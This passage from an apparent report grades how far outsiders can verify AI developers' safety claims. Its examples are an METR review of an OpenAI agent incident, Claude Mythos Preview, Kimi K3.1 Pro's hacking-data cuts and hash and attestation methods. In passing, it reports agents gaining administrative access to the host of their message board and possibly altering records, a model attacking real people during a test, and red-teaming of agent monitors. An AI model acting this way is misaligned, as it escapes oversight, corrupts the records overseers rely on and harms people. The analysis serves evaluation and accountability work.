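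Online critics of the report argued against calling it independent. OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data, could redact the text and would decide whether to invite the same reviewers back. One critic wanted access and editorial freedom like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Others objected that three reviewers were too few, that the reviewers had left out the most alarming week, and that they had analyzed the attack using a model involved in it. One thought the reviewers should have withdrawn publicly when they learned that the agents' habits of coordination had begun before the agreed period.

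Wijk and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They write that this affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims. They also note that OpenAI answered their questions openly and supplied more data on request.

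The critics are right that the report is not independent in the way a crash investigation is. An investigator who worries about being invited back has a reason to soften the wording, and readers can't tell which sentences this changed. But this is less of a concern for the main findings, which embarrassed OpenAI. A company that wanted only a favorable report could have stopped after the first visit, when the investigators had seen a minority of the evidence. Withdrawing would have left the public with only OpenAI's account. The lack of independence matters most for what the report leaves out and for its praise of OpenAI's cooperation.

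On July 28, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR listed what a thorough investigation would need. This section compares that list, as summarized by The Decoder, with what the investigators received.

| Access METR asked for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | Nearly complete transcripts for the agreed dates, by the third visit |
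| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, because training was out of scope |
| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data and retrain the model | None |

An investigator would need the last two items to explain the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one can give the public basic facts sooner. That is a fair defense of the August report as a first step, if somebody does the rest. Some of the rest has begun. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new weaknesses. That work covers safeguards, which the August investigation excluded, but not the origin of the behavior.

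### What a reviewer's report should state

The investigators disclosed enough about their working conditions for critics to object to those conditions in detail. Many reviews disclose less. In 2025, Staufer, Yang and colleagues proposed that every evaluation report include an "audit card", a short standard description of who did the work and under what conditions. A reader needs at least the following to rely on a review.

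- **Independence.** The card should name the reviewers and any past or hoped-for work with the developer. Wijk and colleagues' footnote is a good example, because it describes a pressure on the authors that readers could not otherwise have known about.
- **Payment.** This includes benefits other than fees. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, but accepted the computing credits.
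- **Access and time.** The card should say which models, records and staff the reviewers could reach, for how long, and what they asked for but did not get.
- **Scope.** It should list the questions and dates, say who chose them, and name the important questions left out.
- **Selection of data.** It should explain who chose the records, by what search, and how the reviewers tested whether they were complete.
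- **Redactions.** It should say who could remove or change text, what kinds of material they removed, and whether this affected the conclusions.

Readers most easily overlook the scope of a review. In 2025, METR reviewed OpenAI's method for maliciously fine-tuning gpt-oss, in a review that METR (2025) describes as "intentionally narrow". METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI's guidelines allowed only those that concerned better elicitation or additional tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk and could be carried out within 14 business days. Someone who heard only that METR had reviewed the method might assume that METR had confirmed the results. The review could improve the experiments, but a recommendation to fix a serious flaw would have been out of scope if the fix took two months.

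A good redaction statement can be short. When a reader asked what was missing from METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Sato, who works at METR, listed three things: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He added that none of the redactions affected the conclusions. The public can't confirm that last claim, but it is specific and puts the reviewer's reputation at stake, because a later leak or fuller release could prove it false.

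### Hash commitments

Some technical methods let a reader check part of a confidential review without seeing the evidence. The simplest is a hash, the digital fingerprint mentioned earlier. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and if the function is good, nobody can in practice find two files that produce the same string.

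A developer can use a hash to commit to a file while keeping it secret. It combines the file m with a long random number r and publishes the hash, H(r, m). When it later reveals r and m to a reviewer or the public, whoever receives them can recalculate the hash and see whether it matches. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing the secret. Without it, if the file contained only a refusal rate between 0% and 100% in steps of 0.1 percentage points, an outsider could hash all 1,001 possibilities and see which one matched.

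A match proves that the file existed when the developer published the hash and that nobody has changed it since. This is useful for a danger threshold because the developer can't raise it after seeing the results. A hash also lets a reviewer state exactly which weights they tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues include a hash of the checkpoint in the material that authors would give their confidential panel.

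A hash doesn't show whether the file is true or complete. A developer could commit to twenty sets of test results and later reveal only the best, unless it had to publish a full list of its tests in advance. A hash also can't show whether a file was changed before it was hashed. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on July 20, but the agents had gained administrative access to its host system by July 19, so a hash from July 20 could prove only that nobody altered the copy afterwards. The investigators think the agents are unlikely to have made important changes, but can't rule it out.

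### Attested hardware

A hash can identify the weights in a file, but can't show that a company used those weights in a test. Attested hardware can help. Some chips calculate a hash of the program they load and sign it with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. An outsider can verify the signature and learn that a genuine chip of that type ran that exact program. If the program also records hashes of its inputs, the signed report can cover the model and the test.

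Suppose a developer wants to prove its 99% refusal rate without releasing the model or the requests. It loads the weights, the 1,000 requests and the judge onto an attested machine and publishes the signed result. The public can be fairly sure that this model, these requests and this judge produced 990 refusals. A reviewer who has seen the requests in confidence can confirm that they match the hash and say whether they are any good. This is close to a rerun, except that readers trust the chip's manufacturer instead of repeating the test.

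The signature would be just as valid if the requests or the rubric were poor. The signed result also doesn't show how many other tests the developer ran, or whether the tested model is the one customers use. Proving that the models match would require attestation of the public service too. An attacker who extracts a chip's key can also forge its signatures. People with physical control of the machine have the best chance of extracting the key, and here that would be the developer whose claim the hardware is supposed to verify.

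These methods therefore help most with claims about which files and programs somebody used. They can remove some of the need to trust a developer's record-keeping, but a person still has to judge whether the test was worth running.

### Verdicts for evidence that only reviewers have seen

The table assumes that the reviewers are competent and have published the information an audit card requires.

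| Type of claim | What a confidential review adds | What the public reader still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A second witness who has seen the raw record | Separate evidence, such as the records of whoever was harmed |
| Rate | An outside recount | How the records were chosen, how complete they are, and the error rate of any AI reader |
| Comparison | A check that both systems faced the same test | Evidence that the reviewers had equal access to both |
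| Causal | An outside reading of the records, and experiments if the reviewers can run the model | Access to training data and earlier checkpoints, at least for the reviewers |
| Absence | A search by people with less reason to miss a problem | The reviewers' success rate on planted cases, and a list of what they could not search |
| Adequacy | A second opinion on the developer's argument | The threshold, the reviewers' reasons, and evidence that they were free to publish a disagreement |

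## Grading a release step by step

One release can contain claims at every grade, so the procedure below grades each claim separately. The procedure and its main table are this report's own synthesis, not an established standard.

1. List the safety claims, with the type and scope of each. Include claims that a reader would expect but can't find, such as a result for a test that the developer ran on its previous model.
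2. List the artifacts, and note who can see each one.
3. Give each claim the highest grade its artifacts allow. If reviewers saw more than the public did, give a separate grade for each audience.
4. Lower the grade for any defect that the artifacts don't let an outsider repair.
5. Rewrite the claim at the strength that remains.

If an outsider has already made the check, its result belongs next to the grade.

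### Claim types against artifacts

Each column in the table covers the case where outsiders also have the artifacts in the columns to its left. "New conditions" means "tested under conditions the developer did not choose".

| Type of claim | Score | Prompts and rubric | Transcripts | Code, environment and querying | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Stated only | Inspected | Recomputed, even from one full transcript | Rerun or new conditions | New conditions |
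| Rate | Stated only | Inspected | Recomputed, if the set is complete or random | Rerun or new conditions | New conditions |
| Comparison | Stated only | Inspected | Recomputed, if released for both systems | Rerun or new conditions, if outsiders can query both | New conditions, if outsiders have both |
| Causal | Stated only | Inspected | Inspected | New conditions, if the suspected cause is a prompt, tool or outside safeguard | New conditions, but a cause in training also requires a version trained without it |
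| Absence | Stated only | Inspected | Inspected, though one counterexample refutes it | New conditions, without ever confirming it | New conditions with fine-tuning, still without confirming it |
| Adequacy | Stated only | Inspected, if the threshold and threat model are public | Inspected | Inspected | Inspected |

Machine-checkable proofs are the one exception in the absence row.

Adequacy claims never get a grade above "inspected" because their last step is a judgement about acceptable risk, which nobody can rerun. Their factual premises can get higher grades. An adequacy claim should get no higher a grade than the weakest premise it needs, much as GRADE reviewers use the lowest rating among the outcomes critical to a decision as the overall rating.

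Developers don't always release artifacts in this order. If a developer releases the weights but withholds the prompts, a general claim about the model's ability can reach the highest grade while the published figure remains at "stated only".

### When to lower a grade

Four defects are common enough to need fixed rules.

| Defect | Lower the grade if | Leave it if |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The developer chose which runs, versions or transcripts to release, and nobody can tell what it left out | Outsiders drew a random sample or can produce new runs |
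| Mismatch between the tested and deployed systems | The claim is about the deployed system, but the test used another checkpoint, scaffold or set of safeguards | The difference makes the developer's conclusion harder to reach, as when it tests for dangerous abilities with the safeguards off |
| Too few runs | The margin of error includes results that would reverse the claim | Outsiders can add runs |
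| Unknown judge error | A plausible error rate would reverse the claim | Outsiders can judge the transcripts again |

Each defect lowers the grade by one step, and two defects with the same cause count as one. If a defect breaks the link between the evidence and the claim, as hand-picked transcripts do when the claim is about a rate, the grade falls straight to "stated only". The size of a step is a convention, so the rewritten claim matters more than the grade.

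Suppose a developer says its product refuses 99% of harmful requests and releases all 1,000 transcripts, but outsiders can't query the model. Without that access, the claim can be graded no higher than "recomputed". The transcripts come from a checkpoint saved before the final stage of training, so the claim about the product drops to "inspected". The judge's unknown error rate doesn't lower the grade further, because readers can judge the answers again.

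Step 5 can then partly restore the grade by narrowing the claim. "An earlier checkpoint refused 990 of these 1,000 requests" has no mismatch, so it deserves "recomputed". A careful reader would report both versions, since the narrow one is well supported but customers want to know about the broad one. Vishwarupe and colleagues apply the same idea, which they call right-scaling, to evidence that no outsider can see.

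### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic put out Claude Mythos Preview in a limited release in April 2026. Four claims about it are worth grading: that the model can find previously unknown flaws in software, that it improves on earlier models, that its alignment risk is low, and that a limited release was appropriate.

Most outsiders couldn't query the model, because the release was limited. They had to rely on Anthropic's technical report, its redacted risk assessment and the two outside evaluations.

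The claim about software flaws is an existence claim, and someone other than Anthropic can prove it. When the maintainers of a program confirm a flaw and publish a fix, anyone can compare the old version with the new one, so the evidence that the flaw existed can reach the grade "rerun". Only a transcript could show that the model found the flaw without expert help. The transcript might also explain how to attack the software, so a developer has a good reason to show it only to reviewers. For a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, the developer can publish a hash of the description and reveal the text later, but the public has to rely on the developer's word until then.

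Anthropic's own comparisons with earlier models rely on internal methods, so they stay at "stated only". The outside evaluations are better evidence for whatever they measured, because Anthropic did not run them. But they support a claim of improvement only if the testers gave earlier models the same tasks, with equally good elicitation. A reader who can't see those tasks still has to trust the testers.

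Low alignment risk is an adequacy claim, and the redactions matter most here. A reader can inspect the published part of Anthropic's argument, but if a redacted section contains a premise that the conclusion needs, the whole claim drops to "stated only". Readers often can't tell whether a redaction hides such a premise or a supporting detail. Anthropic could solve this without revealing the contents by labelling each redaction with the step of the argument it belongs to. Tests of hacking ability provide no evidence for this claim. High scores on them make the alignment evidence more important, because a model that is better at hacking could do more damage if it were misaligned.

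The last claim depends on the other three and on further premises about who would get access, what Anthropic would do to prevent misuse, and how much defenders would gain from having the model first. Restricting access probably reduced the risk of misuse, but it also kept most outsiders from testing the model, which made claims about the release harder to check.

| Claim | Type | Grade for the public | What a reader can say |
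|---|---|---|---|
| It finds unknown software flaws | Existence | Up to "rerun" for flaws with a public fix, otherwise stated only | The fixed flaws were real, and Anthropic says the model found them |
| It improves on earlier models | Comparison | Stated only | Anthropic reports better results, and outside tests support this as far as they covered both models |
| Its alignment risk is low | Adequacy | Inspected at most, and stated only if a necessary premise is redacted | Anthropic judged the risk low, on an argument the public can read in part |
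| A limited release was appropriate | Adequacy | No higher than the claim about alignment risk | Limiting access removed some risks, but the public can't check that the rest were acceptable |

Reviewers may have been able to reach higher grades. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that Anthropic's policy commits it to minimizing redactions and giving external reviewers private versions of its risk reports. They also report that Anthropic ran one evaluation on a fixed collection of about 100,000 human-checked web documents to make it reproducible. An outsider would still need both the collection and the model to rerun it.

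The April claims are about Mythos Preview, but the model that attacked real people during UK AISI's test in July was Mythos 5. Its behavior can't settle those claims, though it is a reason to examine Anthropic's methods for judging alignment more closely.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and said it had removed cyberattack material from the model's training. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's reason: "We aim not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier" of hacking ability. On Moonshot's internal test, the released model scored 81.0%, while a similar version trained with the cyberattack material scored 90.5%.

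*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the comparison in more detail. Moonshot had noticed that the model's hacking ability rose steadily with more training, and traced this to security content in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practices tasks and receives rewards. The company removed both and kept the general coding tasks. In the test, a model had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software with the usual defenses switched on, and it passed a task if it succeeded within three attempts.

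Moonshot has since released the weights on Hugging Face, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports. It is unclear whether Moonshot also released the comparison version. Doing so would have defeated the purpose of the cuts, so the grades below assume it did not.

The older Kimi K3 can't serve as a substitute, because comparing it with K3.1 Pro wouldn't separate the effect of the missing data from the effect of extra training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with substantially more computing power spent on the later stages of training.

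Outsiders can't rerun the tests behind the 81.0% figure either, since the tasks are internal. They can test the released model on similar tasks, using flaws that became public after the release, which the model can't have seen in training because its weights no longer change. The model's size limits who can run these tests. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face lists 2.8 trillion parameters at 8-bit precision, or about 2.8 terabytes. Anyone who tests the model through Moonshot's own service instead should first confirm that the service runs the released version.

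The published scores are some evidence of how large Moonshot's test was. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports two more scores, 33.3% for K3 and 85.7% for V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek's rival open model.

| Model | Published score | Equivalent out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison version, without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
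| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

If all four scores are shares of the same set of tasks, the only set sizes up to 200 that fit them are 21 and its multiples. The test therefore probably had 21 tasks. It could have had 42, but only if all four models happened to solve an even number of them.

With 21 tasks, the gap between 90.5% and 81.0% is two tasks. In the case most favorable to Moonshot's claim, the two versions agreed on 19 tasks and the comparison version alone solved the other two. If the versions were equally capable, each of those two tasks was as likely to favor one version as the other, so both would favor the comparison version one time in four. With 42 tasks and the same percentages, the gap would be four tasks and the chance would be one in 16. Maier concludes that removing the data had a "measurable but limited effect", but with so few tasks,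 the gap could be due to chance.

Allowing three attempts per task could hide part of a real effect. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, scores of 90.5% and 81.0% within three attempts would correspond to success rates of about 54% and 43% on a single attempt. Moonshot could publish the number of tasks and the result of each attempt without helping any attacker. These data would show whether the gap was larger than it looks or due to chance.

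Moonshot's causal claim is probably right about the direction of the effect, since it would be surprising if removing hacking material from training made no difference to hacking ability. The size of the effect is less certain. Moonshot made both cuts together, so the comparison can't show which one mattered. Two separately trained models can also differ slightly by chance, even with the same data.

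| Claim | Type | Grade for the public | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The released model scores 81.0% on Moonshot's test | Rate | Stated only | The tasks are internal |
| The released model is good at exploiting known flaws | Rate, with no figure | New conditions | The cost of running it |
| The released model is far better at this than K3 | Comparison | New conditions | Equal elicitation of both models |
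| Removing the data cut the score from 90.5% to 81.0% | Causal | Stated only | No comparison version, and probably a gap of two tasks |
| The release does not extend the frontier of hacking ability | Adequacy | Stated only | Comparisons with other companies' models on an internal test |

The third claim gets less weight in Moonshot's announcement but has better support than the fourth. A rise from seven tasks to 17 is very unlikely to be luck, and outsiders can test both models because both have open weights. The safest reading of Moonshot's figures is therefore that the released model is much better at hacking than its predecessor, despite the cuts.

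The claim about the frontier is weaker. Constantin says the aim was not to push the limits of freely available models. On that reading, the comparison version would have been one task ahead of DeepSeek's model, and the released version is one task behind it. The company also says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. That comparison is harder for outsiders to repeat because they would need Moonshot's tasks or a good replacement. Neither comparison tests what would happen if someone trained the released model on the missing material, which would take a worst-case fine-tuning test like OpenAI's for gpt-oss.

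Independent testing of this kind is feasible. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* covered the predecessor in July. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading US models. Moonshot reported a similar score for K3, 33.3%, but on different tests, so the match means little. Running the same outside tests on K3.1 Pro would show how far it had advanced on K3. To check the effect of the cuts, Moonshot would have to let a reviewer such as UK AISI run the comparison version in confidence. The causal claim could then reach "rerun" for the reviewer, but the public would still have to take the reviewer's word for it.

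A fair rewrite of the original claim would be: "Moonshot reports that, on a small internal test, its released model solved slightly fewer hacking tasks than a version trained without the cuts. The difference could be due to chance."

### Navaie's code for safety research

The procedure above grades a release as published. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes eight principles for researchers to follow before they publish, including transparency, full reporting of failures, independent verification and a structured list of uncertainties. A scorer reads a paper and gives it 0 (absent), 1 (partial) or 2 (met) on each principle. The requirements depend on how people will use the claim. Exploratory work mainly has to label its conjectures, list its uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest, while a claim used to justify deployment should meet all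 eight principles.

The code sets out four levels of disclosure for material that is dangerous or commercially sensitive. The last column below adds the grade that would usually be available to the public at each level.

| Level | What the researcher releases | Highest grade for the public |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where legal, the evaluation pipeline and overall results | Rerun, if the public can query the model |
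| L1, redacted | The same, without sensitive prompts, weights or attack details | Inspected, or higher for claims that don't depend on the missing parts |
| L2, controlled | Sensitive artifacts, but only to vetted outsiders | Stated only, though the vetted outsiders may be able to rerun the test |
| L3, delayed | The existence of the material and the reason for the delay, with the artifacts to follow | Stated only until the release |

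The main difference from the procedure here is that a paper can fully satisfy Navaie's transparency principle at L2 or L3 if it explains what it withheld and why. That is a reasonable measure of the researcher's conduct, but a reader who saw a full score for transparency might not realize that the public can't check the claim. The code's separate principle that a claim should be no stronger than its evidence could correct this. The code also allows a documented exception for dangerous information, even when a claim justifies deployment. Vishwarupe and colleagues would automatically treat such a claim as weaker, but Navaie's paper does not.

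Navaie's procedure for approving exceptions is more detailed than theirs. A committee of at least three people decides, including the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. They must describe who could misuse the material, estimate the harm, consider ways to reduce it, choose a level on the ladder and set a date or condition for reconsidering. They also sign a public log. Anyone can appeal, and at least half the members of the committee that hears the appeal must be new. The lead researcher is an awkward choice for the first committee, since that person may have the most to lose from disclosure, but naming the members makes it harder to justify withholding material with a vague claim of danger.

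Navaie tried the rubric on eight well-known papers, including the GPT-4 technical report. A second person scored three of them, and the two scorers agreed on about 20 of 24 scores. Their weighted kappa was 0.79, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that two people can apply the rubric in much the same way, but Navaie acknowledges that three papers are too few to show how reliable it is in general.

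The paper's text says that independent verification and uncertainty accounting both scored near zero in every group of papers, but its results table supports this only for uncertainty accounting. The average verification scores for the four groups were 0.75, 0, 1 and 1 out of 2. Full reporting was the other principle that scored zero in every group. The general point about verification may still be right, because a paper can score 1 for strong internal checks without any outside check. Readers can notice the discrepancy because the paper includes the table.

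In a separate pilot, Navaie alone scored ten papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. The 95% interval for the share of papers that cite such support is 0 to 27.8%, and Navaie argues that even the upper figure means the practice cannot be common. If the ten papers are representative, the interval does rule out the possibility that most papers have such support. But a paper can't cite a replication done after it was published. The pilot therefore measures how often researchers obtain an outside check before publishing, and doesn't show how many of the ten claims others tested later. A larger study of at least 30 papers with two scorers is under way.

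Navaie's scores apply to whole papers, so they can help a journal or funder decide what to require. They would be less useful for the Kimi release, where outsiders can test the released model but not the effect of the cuts. A single transparency score would understate how well outsiders can check claims about the model and overstate how well they can check claims about the cuts.

### Whether grading rewards openness over quality

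A critic could object that this procedure gives high grades to developers who publish a lot, even if their tests are bad. A sloppy evaluation with public code can reach "rerun", while a careful government test with secret tasks remains "stated only" for the public. Navaie acknowledges a similar limitation, that the rubric measures visible research practices, which may not match the quality of the research.

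The objection is correct if someone reads the grades as marks for quality. Meta's cybersecurity tests were open enough for Google to rerun them and find that they badly underestimated the models. Before that rerun, a reader would have been wrong to trust Meta's conclusion just because the code was public. A reader today could sensibly trust a confidential test by a tester with a good record over an open test that nobody has checked.

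This is why the result of any check should appear beside the grade, and why the grades shouldn't be averaged into a score for each company. An average would encourage developers to publish many trivial claims with complete artifacts, which could hide the one claim that mattered. Openness about one thing also doesn't raise the grade of everything else. Moonshot made the weights public, but the central claim about the cuts is still graded "stated only".

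Navaie also proposes that journals and funders choose some important claims by lottery and pay for independent verification. Developers would have less reason to publish artifacts that look impressive but don't work, because they couldn't predict which ones would be tested. The rule would favor large companies if researchers had to pay for the verification themselves. Navaie suggests that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety budgets for it.

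### Whether grading penalizes careful developers

The second objection is that the most responsible developers will get the worst grades. A company that looks hard for dangerous abilities will have more material that it can't publish than a company that never looks. If a regulator or a newspaper counts "stated only" against a company, it makes commercial sense to stop looking.

Grading a release separately for each audience is part of the answer. A developer can show dangerous transcripts to a government institute and earn "recomputed" or "rerun" for that reviewer, with "stated only" for the public. If it also publishes whatever is safe to release, the public has good reasons to take its claim seriously, even though the public grade stays low.

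Step 1 includes missing claims to account for developers that never ran a test. If one developer reports a confidential test for weapons risk and another reports nothing, the first developer's claim gets a low grade and the second developer's row is empty. A reader should worry more about the empty row, unless the second developer's model is clearly too weak for the test to matter.

Warnings should be graded like other claims, because a warning about a model's dangerous abilities can also serve as an advertisement for them or as an argument for restricting competitors. The claim that Mythos Preview could find unknown software flaws was both a reason for caution and a reason for customers to want access, and it should get the same grade whichever purpose it serves. Some people would exempt warnings from grading because they think a false alarm is usually less harmful than a false reassurance.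 That argument has some force when a decision can't wait, and a government may reasonably act on a warning that it can't yet check.

Careful developers are still at some disadvantage, because evidence too dangerous to show even a confidential reviewer can't persuade outsiders that a model is safe. This is unfair to honest developers, but outsiders can't distinguish them from dishonest developers who give the same reason for withholding evidence.
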